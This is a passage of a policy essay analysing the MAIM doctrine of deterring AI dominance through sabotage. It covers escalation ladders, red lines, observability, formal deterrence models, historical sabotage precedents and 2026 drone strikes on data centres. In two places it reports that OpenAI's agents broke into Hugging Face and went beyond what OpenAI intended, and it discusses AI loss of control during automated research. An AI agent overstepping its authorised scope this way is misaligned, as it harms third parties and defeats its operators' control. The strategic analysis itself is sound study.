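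State A would therefore have to decide much of its response before it had anyone to accuse. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and possible responses in advance. They admit that leaders may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat, but think letting the partner know about the preparations would help deter cheating.

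## Deterring violations by threatening sabotage

Sabotage would be State A's quickest way to stop State B's run without State B's cooperation. If State A needs two months to respond, it has a 37 per cent chance of finding the hidden site in time. With an attack ready in advance, it could act on any warning that came before the end of the run, and its chance of finding the site in time would rise to 54 per cent. Knowing this might deter State B from starting the run.

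In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Under their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. MAIM doesn't require an agreement, though its supporters think it could lead to one.

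### The case for MAIM

Suppose a rival is close to superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may invent weapons faster than anyone can counter them, and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone. Other states are in danger either way, and promises of peaceful use will not reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, makes the same point to American readers by asking how Washington would react if Beijing were about to pull ahead.

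They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months may matter little while people do the research, but in a recursion it could become overwhelming. The risk of losing control would also be greatest then, when people were supervising the work least.

Frontier projects are also easy to find and hard to protect. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centres this large and hot can't easily be built underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A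 developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

For these reasons, MAIM's proponents think the regime already exists in rough form. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign AI projects, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign technology. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates this descriptive claim from the normative claim that states should preserve the standoff and make it more stable. A reader could accept the descriptive claim and still think the standoff is a disaster to escape from.

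Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider treaties ineffective without force behind them, because nobody could stop a state that secretly broke an agreed halt. A state that could disable a forbidden project would not have to wait for sanctions to work or for the violator to change its mind.

### The ladder and how to steady it

The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes four rungs: covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical ("kinetic") attacks on AI infrastructure, and broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. An attacker that starts low gives the target a chance to back down and may not need to escalate. The lower rungs are deterrence by denial, because they are meant to make the project fail, while the highest is deterrence by punishment.

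*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, suggests several ways to keep a small attack from becoming a war. Rivals would agree on the steps of escalation beforehand, so that neither side mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider attack. They would build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and do less damage to military or civilian systems nearby. They would also open their projects to one another through inspections and other transparency measures. Eventually they might share control of off-switches that could stop a dangerous project without an attack.

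Governments would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty deliberately kept each side vulnerable too, but it left their retaliatory weapons secure, whereas under MAIM states would have to leave their most valuable AI projects exposed to sabotage.

### Retaliation and prevention

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make MAD effective and finds that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. The first row of the table gives the difference that Hendrycks and Khoja consider most important, and the remaining rows follow Wildeford and Delaney's list.

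| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the threat | Retaliate after an attack | Stop a project before it succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear launch, which is one unmistakable event | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Warning | The defender sees the missiles coming | Rivals may miss an advance or misjudge it |
| Attribution | The defender knows who attacked | The source of an AI-enabled attack may be hard to trace |
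| After a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether the ability to respond would survive |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Uncertain, because the owner can harden, disperse or rebuild the target |
| Accidental loss of control | Warheads don't launch themselves | An advanced AI system might act on its own |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Governments have not adopted the idea |

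Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because the project looks like an imminent threat, so the state does not need a force that can survive a first strike. They add that nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects sabotage from anyone has a reason to hold back.

They are right about attribution, but prevention is harder than retaliation in one respect. Sabotage has to stop every project that could succeed, whereas a few surviving missiles can devastate a country. If State B ran three projects and State A had an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all three would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

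A formal model brings out what is missing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear power considering a first strike weighs the prize, V, against the damage it would suffer in retaliation, D, and the cost of the attempt, I. If π is its chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can respond, striking pays only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

With illustrative values of 100 for D and 1 for I, the prize must exceed about 12 to be worth the risk when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Submarines keep π low, so almost no prize is large enough. In the model, nothing similar restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The model assumes that the first state to build a controllable AGI dominates completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AGI,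 both states are ruined anyway.

This result depends on assuming complete dominance. Delaney thinks even a superintelligence might fail to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for a retaliatory strike. In that case, MAD would still restrain the leader, and the laggard would have less reason to sabotage anything.

### Where to draw the line

Deterrence requires the target to know what will provoke a response. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis's first objection, in the MIRI essay, is that this line comes too late. The step from permitted uses, such as writing software without supervision, to fully automated AI research is very short, and some people think the resulting cycle of AI improvement could finish before rivals noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections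 have the cycle taking months to years.

The disagreement matters because State A is more likely to notice a recursion that lasts longer. With an illustrative 15 per cent chance of detection a month, it would have an 8 per cent chance of noticing one that lasted two weeks and an 86 per cent chance of noticing one that lasted a year. A recursion would probably need far more than 20,000 chips, so State A's chances might be better. But it would see only the buildings, not the research inside them.

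The second objection is that State B could approach the line in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI systems do half of State B's AI research in January and the share rises by five percentage points a month. By November they do all of it, yet no single monthly increase gave State A an obvious reason to attack. State B might also cross the line unintentionally, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will do, and its abilities may keep growing after training.

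Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to work, and they want rivals to keep discussing which developments would provoke them. If talks failed, they argue, an early and limited attack would show the target that it had gone too far.

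An ambiguous red line works well when the target loses little by staying far from it. A foreign government gives up very little by leaving the American grid alone. But an AI developer gains more with each step towards automated research, so if the line is vague, it has reason to keep going until a rival responds.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor either far more easily than a model's abilities, though a line there would also delay some of AI's benefits. A verified agreement can set such lines. For example, it can require states to declare their chips, which State A can enforce without judging how capable a model is.

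### Seeing a rival's progress

Even a clear line is useless if State A can't tell when State B has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state may miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or may misread normal activity and sabotage a harmless project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early commentary on the MAIM proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about premature attacks.

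Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Frightened governments would spy, guess and perhaps attack even if nobody had named the practice MAIM. That is true, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate also makes it easier for governments to act on a guess.

If State A sabotaged State B's projects after every alarm in the illustrative monthly check, about two thirds of its attacks would happen while State B was complying with the agreement. Each of those attacks would give State B a grievance and a reason to hide more.

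A government can also have good intelligence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, partly because American security is unlikely to keep it out. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might watch the decisive project for months without becoming alarmed.

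### Stopping a project or only slowing it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch training closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can return to the last good one. Damage to hardware would probably not reach every chip, especially if several organisations ran different kinds of equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

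If State A disabled 11 per cent of State B's chips on day 60, the remaining 85 days of work would take about 96 days. If it destroyed half of them, the work would take 170 days. State A would have gained time for diplomacy, but State B would still finish the model unless State A attacked again.

War games suggest the same conclusion. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. This is weak evidence, because a game's result depends heavily on its rules, but it does show that mutual sabotage can leave the gap between two rivals, which is what they fear, largely unchanged.

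Delaney mentions that an attacker might also persuade a state that its model contains hidden flaws, whether or not it does. The state would then hesitate to trust the model with weapons or military planning, and it could not dominate anyone without relying on the model for these.

How reliable sabotage has to be depends on what the target would lose by holding back. Let V be the value that State B places on dominance, W the value of what it keeps if it gives up the attempt, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project. If a sabotaged project leaves State B with nothing, it will hold back only when

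W > (1 − s)V, or s > 1 − W/V.

To deter a violation, sabotage must work at least 80 per cent of the time if dominance is worth five times as much as holding back, and at least 99 per cent of the time if dominance is worth a hundred times as much.

The RAND researchers, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise the extreme case in which a state would lose essentially the same thing by halting as by being attacked, namely "loss of the program". W is then zero, so State B may as well carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that MAIM can raise W. States would threaten only especially risky work, such as a recursion, so a government that stayed with safer AI development would keep a valuable industry. This is a good answer, provided that rivals can tell the two kinds of work apart.

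Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. If it hardened its sites and rejected talks despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have strong evidence of its intentions.

Abecassis thinks that denial alone is too weak and that a credible threat would have to include punishment. The formula shows why this is tempting. If State B also expects to lose P when sabotage succeeds, it holds back when

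s > (V − W) ÷ (V + P).

With V at 100, W at 1 and P at 100, sabotage needs to work only about half the time instead of 99 per cent. But inflicting a loss as large as the value of the hoped-for dominance would require attacks on a great power's wider economy or armed forces, which are at the top of the escalation ladder.

### Whether a government would dare

A state that is able to sabotage its rival may still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that vague lines can deter. The threat supports their point about ambiguity but counts against their case for MAIM, because it deters severe cyberattacks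 and MAIM needs states to be willing to carry some out.

A leading state could exploit this. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and commits to massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff in which the two sides have never agreed on red lines or steps of escalation.

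Current norms are another obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Rehman and colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, consider the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the threat, reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, as happened with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

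Attitudes may already be changing. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The attacks showed that a state would fire on a commercial data centre, but they are poor evidence of how nuclear rivals would act, since neither host country has nuclear weapons.

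American analysts now discuss the same options openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI might affect competition with China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The article's headline suggests more support for bombing than its quotations do, since Stokes calls physical attacks the most dangerous option.

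Governments are therefore probably much less willing to use the rungs near the top of the ladder. A reader who commented on Delaney's review put the chance that China would use the lower rungs at about 95 per cent, and the chance of direct strikes at 20 per cent. But the lower rungs are the least likely to stop a determined project.

### Sparing a rival that holds back

A threat to attack unless State B stops is also a promise not to attack if it stops. If State B expects sabotage whatever it does, it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military hackers don't need much excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, which makes the promise harder to believe. Even if the hackers only prepare, State B may not be able to tell how far they have gone.

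Let m be the chance that State A sabotages State B even though State B has held back. State B then complies only when

(1 − m)W > (1 − s)V.

If dominance is worth five times as much to State B as holding back, sabotage of a reckless project has to work 80 per cent of the time to deter it, provided State A never sabotages cautious projects. If m, the chance that sabotage stops a cautious project, is 30 per cent, that figure rises to 86 per cent. Deterrence therefore depends on State A's restraint as well as its skill, and if State A sabotages cautious and reckless projects equally often, no amount of sabotage will deter State B.

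The leading state also has to assure the others that it won't use its lead to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might give this assurance to governments tempted by preventive conflict. Besides diplomacy, the paper's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how a model behaves, using hardware to avoid building AIs with certain capabilities, and changing the government's internal procedures for using powerful AI and going to war.

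Delaney suggests that such a rule might forbid a model to help overthrow a foreign government and tell it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage no longer faces the pressures that make governments keep promises, so its rivals would be relying on its self-interest instead. Delaney does find one reason for hope, which is that even a state almost sure to win might prefer trade and growth to the expense and trouble of subduing a nuclear power.

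### Weak locks and missile threats

MAIM also needs security that keeps out criminals but not rival states, which Barnett and Scher described as a narrow range. Supporters of MAIM think governments can aim for that range. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a post presenting the MAIM paper, uses a scale on which levels 3 and 4 protect against insiders and non-state groups, and level 5 protects against leading states. The post calls level 5 remarkably daunting and arguably much less crucial. Delaney lists stopping short of level 5 among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt.

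But the gap in hacking ability between criminals and states may not last. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a government's help, and a group with a similar system could attempt attacks that once required an intelligence agency. If a developer leaves a weakness for the Chinese or US government to exploit, anyone else who finds it could exploit it too. Inspections could replace some of the spying, but rivals would still need a way to stop the project, such as a jointly controlled off-switch.

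Developers might also become too secure to sabotage covertly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if AI-assisted surveillance and better defences made covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. MAIM would then depend solely on the threat of ballistic attacks, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. States would have no milder way to show displeasure. The United States might also mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear.

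Cheaper training would eventually leave even a missile strike without a target. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a state could hide it almost anywhere. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable and easier to verify.

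### The odds and the alternatives

Few people have put numbers on all this. Delaney does so for a case in which China tries to stop an American project. The chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless is about 70 per cent. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that delayed the project by at least six months. If that happened, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down and not risk a world war. Together these give

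0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The commenter on Delaney's review used 90, 95 and 70 per cent and arrived at about 60 per cent, but that included any persistent campaign of low-level sabotage, even one that achieved little. Another reader thought 70 per cent was far too high for the first step, because elderly party leaders would find the threat outlandish and Chinese companies would keep assuring them that they were only slightly behind. These figures are all personal judgements, but they suggest that constant minor sabotage is much more likely than a standoff that restrains anyone.

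Later modelling assumes both sides can commit sabotage. Help Net Security describes a model by the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories in which two nations each build up their own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and can also degrade the other's. The model does not yet include corruption of training data or of the chip supply chain, two of the quieter ways to slow a rival, which the researchers leave to later work.

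Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, without having to win the race or slow it down. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

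Resilience and MAIM conflict. A state that could withstand whatever a rival's AGI did to it would have much less reason to attack the rival's project. But a resilient AI industry is also hard to sabotage, and rivals that did not yet feel equally safe might see its defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### How inspections and threats could support each other

Verification would let a state threaten far fewer targets. Suppose State B has 20 large data centres and State A knows only that one of them is carrying out a banned run. An attack on all 20 would hit 19 that serve hospitals, banks and other customers. If State A could rule out 18 of them using power meters and sampled records, it could ask to inspect the last two and might not have to attack anything. With a full register of declared sites, it could also limit its threat to large clusters missing from the register. Hendrycks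 and Khoja make the related point that transparency would let states commit to earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

The threat could in turn make inspections more attractive. Let a be the yearly chance that State A attacks State B by mistake without inspections, b the chance with them, K the harm that such an attack would do and E the cost to State B of exposing its secrets. State B gains from accepting inspectors if

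(a − b)K > E.

In a hypothetical case where inspections cut the annual chance of a mistaken attack from 10 to 1 per cent, and the attack would do $50 billion of harm, inspections would be worth $4.5 billion a year to State B. Coe and Vaynman attributed the rarity of arms control to the danger that inspections pose to the inspected state. Under a threat of sabotage, refusing inspections is also dangerous because it makes a mistaken attack more likely.

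State B could instead spend the $4.5 billion on hardening its data centres with concrete and better computer security. The threat leads to verification only if inspectors cost less than hardening, or if hardening is itself dangerous. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. State A would then be threatening a building project that might have an innocent purpose.

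Abecassis argues that the idea is circular. A state is supposed to gain transparency by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a red line, but without transparency it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. The MIRI essay concludes that the state might have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which seems unprecedented, and that it could hardly trust what a rival disclosed under coercion.

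State A can avoid this circularity at sites it can already see by declaring that refusing to admit inspectors to a very large data centre will itself count as crossing the line. It can tell whether inspectors were admitted without knowing what the chips are computing. The method fails for hidden sites, because State A doesn't know where to request an inspection. It would work best early, while frontier training still needs enormous buildings.

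State B would still worry that inspectors were choosing targets, as Iraq had reason to in the 1990s. It might ask State A to promise not to sabotage any site open to inspection. That promise would reward restraint, but State B would struggle to check it because careful sabotage could look like ordinary failures. At the failure rate Meta reported for its large training run, a run on 20,000 chips would have about ten unexpected interruptions a day, so a few more could go unnoticed.

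## What past sabotage achieved

Supporters of MAIM think a state could cripple a rival's AI project fairly easily, while critics such as Abecassis think sabotage would only delay it. There is no public record of an attack meant to stop a frontier training run. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and, since March 2026, on commercial data centres. The important facts in each case are how long the attack delayed the programme, what the attacker spent or lost, and what the target did next.

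### Heavy water in Norway

During the Second World War, German physicists hoped to build a nuclear reactor using heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. Nearly all their supply came from one plant at Vemork in Norway. A British attempt to reach it in November 1942 failed, and 41 men died. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed the production equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water without losing anyone, but the plant was working again within a few months.

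An American air raid that November killed about 20 Norwegian civilians and did little damage to the heavy-water equipment. But it led the Germans to give up production at Vemork and ship the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians. The whole campaign took 15 months, and about 80 people died in it.

Kurt Diebner, a leader of the German nuclear project, said after the war that losing the Norwegian supply of heavy water was the main reason the project never had a working reactor. The historian Mark Walker gives more weight to the German army's decision in early 1942 to leave the research at laboratory scale, because it had concluded that nuclear weapons would not affect the outcome of the war. The attacks may therefore have prevented Germany from completing a reactor but made almost no difference to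 whether it built a bomb.

The sabotage of Germany's heavy water supply worked as well as it did because Germany had no second source and had wrongly ruled out graphite, which American physicists used instead. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few factories and is much harder to replace than a single data centre.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

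On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq, shortly before it was due to start operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The consequences for Israel were minor. It lost no aircraft, the UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States held back some fighter deliveries for a few months.

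The effect on Iraq is more disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources and interviews, found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and the IAEA would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead secret work on enriching uranium. By one often-cited estimate, the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 over the following decade. Western intelligence agencies largely missed it until 1991.

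There are two good objections to the conclusion that the raid backfired. First, Saddam may have wanted a bomb even without the raid. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Hal Brands and David Palkki, 2011) cites captured Iraqi records in which Saddam was already discussing in the late 1970s how a bomb would help in a war with Israel. Second, the raid closed off the plutonium route and left Iraq with a slower, harder one. Braut-Hegghammer accepts the second point but adds that Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

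Estimates of the delay therefore range from about ten years to less than zero, if the raid hastened a decision that Saddam might otherwise have put off. It seems more certain that the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme they could not see.

### Al-Kibar, where Syria did not rebuild

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later described it as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the wreckage and put up another building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

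Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor. Israel may have made it easier for Syria not to retaliate by not acknowledging the attack until 2018, which left President Assad free to play it down. Syria also relied heavily on foreign help, and its civil war began less than four years after the attack.

Al-Kibar is the strongest evidence that sabotage can work, since one attack seems to have ended the project with little harm to the attacker. But it is a poor guide to a contest between great powers. Syria could not easily replace what it had bought from North Korea, whereas the United States and China each have many data centres and thousands of engineers who know how to train a frontier model.

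### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of a technical project. Reporting attributes it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), by Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, compares the worm's code with IAEA inspection reports. It concludes that Stuxnet was probably why Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

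Iran replaced the machines within months, and its monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010. Obama administration officials told The New York Times that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence for any lasting delay inconclusive and suggested that Iran may even have benefited by learning where it was vulnerable. The two views are partly compatible, because Iran might have expanded faster without the worm, and output figures can't show how much faster.

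The attack killed nobody, but it had other harmful effects. The worm spread to computers around the world, and security researchers analysed it and published what they found. Iran invested heavily in its own hackers, whom American prosecutors later accused of attacking dozens of US banks. It also learned to respond to sabotage by escalating. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far closer to weapons grade than before.

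### Data centres as targets in 2026

The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 did more lasting damage than first reports suggested. Two days later, Amazon estimated that restoring power and connections would take "at least a day" (The National, 2026, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*). More than six months later, it admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones (groups of data centres) in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

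The strikes may have hit fairly few computers. An internal Amazon document listed 14 racks of servers out of action and five more affected in a building that took a direct hit, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Czech news site Centrum.cz in *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. But the strikes also damaged the structure and the power supply, firefighting flooded parts of the site, and the cooling failed. Further attacks then interrupted the repairs. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline.

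Customers with copies elsewhere fared much better. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its services to another region overnight. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain had left before the April disruption. In Kyiv, a Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre owned by the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in 20 suffered because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* adds that Ukrainian drones struck three data centres run by the Russian technology company Yandex in October, disrupting services and damaging AI infrastructure.

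One of the three, in Kaluga, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, more than twice what State B's hidden site would draw. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point claimed that its drones had disabled several of the site's modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). That claim and the Russian defence ministry's announcement of a strike on a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December each come from one side in a war and are hard to check. The extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026).

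Russia had little spare capacity. Industry sources cited in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* estimate that customers already occupy nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud resources. Some companies have begun moving work to Kazakhstan or looking for sites in Belarus. President Putin ordered private data centres to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks. A state that can requisition computers this quickly can use them to resume an interrupted project.

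### How the Gulf states responded

*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that construction continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf after the strikes, though insurance costs rose sharply and some foreign developers became more cautious. Iran had been trying to make cooperation with American technology companies more dangerous, but that cooperation deepened. In July the United States gave two Emirati companies access to advanced AI chips without an export licence until April 2027, according to *A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026).

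The UAE may instead make its data centres harder to hit. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* said the country is likely to replace most of a planned 5-gigawatt campus with a network of sites across its territory, and is considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. G42, the company leading the project, says work is going as planned. An Oracle executive told The National that the company was reluctant to say where all its new sites were (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

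These precautions are reasonable, but they would make a verified agreement harder to reach, because inspectors need to know where the data centres are. Iraq also hid its nuclear work after the strike on Osirak, although the Emirates is hiding from missiles and has no agreement to evade. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) expects data centres that serve armed forces to join the kind of target lists that Cold War planners kept for airfields and missile silos. If so, governments will have a reason to conceal even their permitted sites.

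Nets and jamming equipment are fairly cheap ways to protect a data centre, but interceptors and underground halls cost enough to make a commercial one much less profitable. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage from its project would probably pay for them anyway.

### AI as attacker and defender

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face is some evidence that AI systems can get into a real company's network without a person directing each step, and that many can work on the same attack at once. A state with similar systems could look for weaknesses at far more sites than its human hackers could.

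A secret project could be harder to break into than Hugging Face, however, because Hugging Face is a commercial platform that anyone can reach over the internet, while a secret project could cut most of its outside connections. Saboteurs also need to do lasting damage once they are inside. Stuxnet got into a guarded plant, but Iran recovered within months. More skilful attackers would face the same quick recovery unless they could do damage that takes longer to repair.

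The agents' behaviour should worry the attacker too, because they went beyond what OpenAI had intended. A government that used such agents for a limited attack couldn't be confident that the attack would stay limited, and its rival might think any escalation was deliberate.

Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws in their own software and fix them first. They have full access to their own code and machines, but they have to cover every important weakness, while an attacker may need only one. Which side gains more could change with each generation of models. Wildeford and Delaney likewise expect AI to change how easily China could steal American models, but they don't try to predict whether theft will become easier or harder.

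### What State B would still have

Suppose State A destroys State B's hidden data centre on day 60 of the 145-day run. The delay is

delay = r + w,

where r is the time State B needs to get replacement chips working and w is the training time lost since the last surviving copy of the model. These illustrative figures show how much the delay depends on State B's preparations:

| Replacement chips ready after | Delay with a copy elsewhere, one day old | Delay with no copy elsewhere |
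|---|---|---|
| 7 days (a reserve site) | 8 days | 67 days |
| 4 months | 121 days | 180 days |
| 12 months | 366 days | 425 days |

Keeping a copy costs almost nothing, so State A should assume that one exists. A reserve site would double the cost of State B's hidden chips, because it would need another 20,000 with fast links between them, whereas MiroHost's customers needed ordinary servers. State B would also have two sites to hide. If the second were as easy to find as the first, State A's chance of discovering at least one during the run would rise from 54 to 79 per cent.

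Without a reserve, the attack would gain State A several months, though fewer than the table suggests. State B's researchers would still have their code and skills, and could keep improving their methods while they waited. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, a four-month wait would cut the remaining 85 days of training to about 59, provided the new methods worked on the half-trained model. The net delay would then be about three months.

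State A could steal the model as well as destroy the site. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft may help if State A mainly fears falling behind, but if it fears that people will lose control of the model, theft makes matters worse by giving a second government a copy.

State B would also still have its 1,000,000 declared chips. With a surviving copy of the model, it could expel the inspectors and use all of them to finish the run:

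(85 ÷ 145) × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^20) ≈ 147,000 seconds, or about 1.7 days.

Reorganising the declared data centres would be faster than rebuilding the hidden one, even if it took a month. To prevent the reorganisation, State A would have to be ready to attack the declared sites too.

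## How a detected violation can lead to attacks and nuclear threats

If State A is ready to strike State B's declared data centres as well as the hidden one, State B has to treat any attack as the possible start of a campaign against its whole AI industry. The two governments could reach this point through decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time, even if State B had never cheated.

### From an anomaly to a nuclear alert

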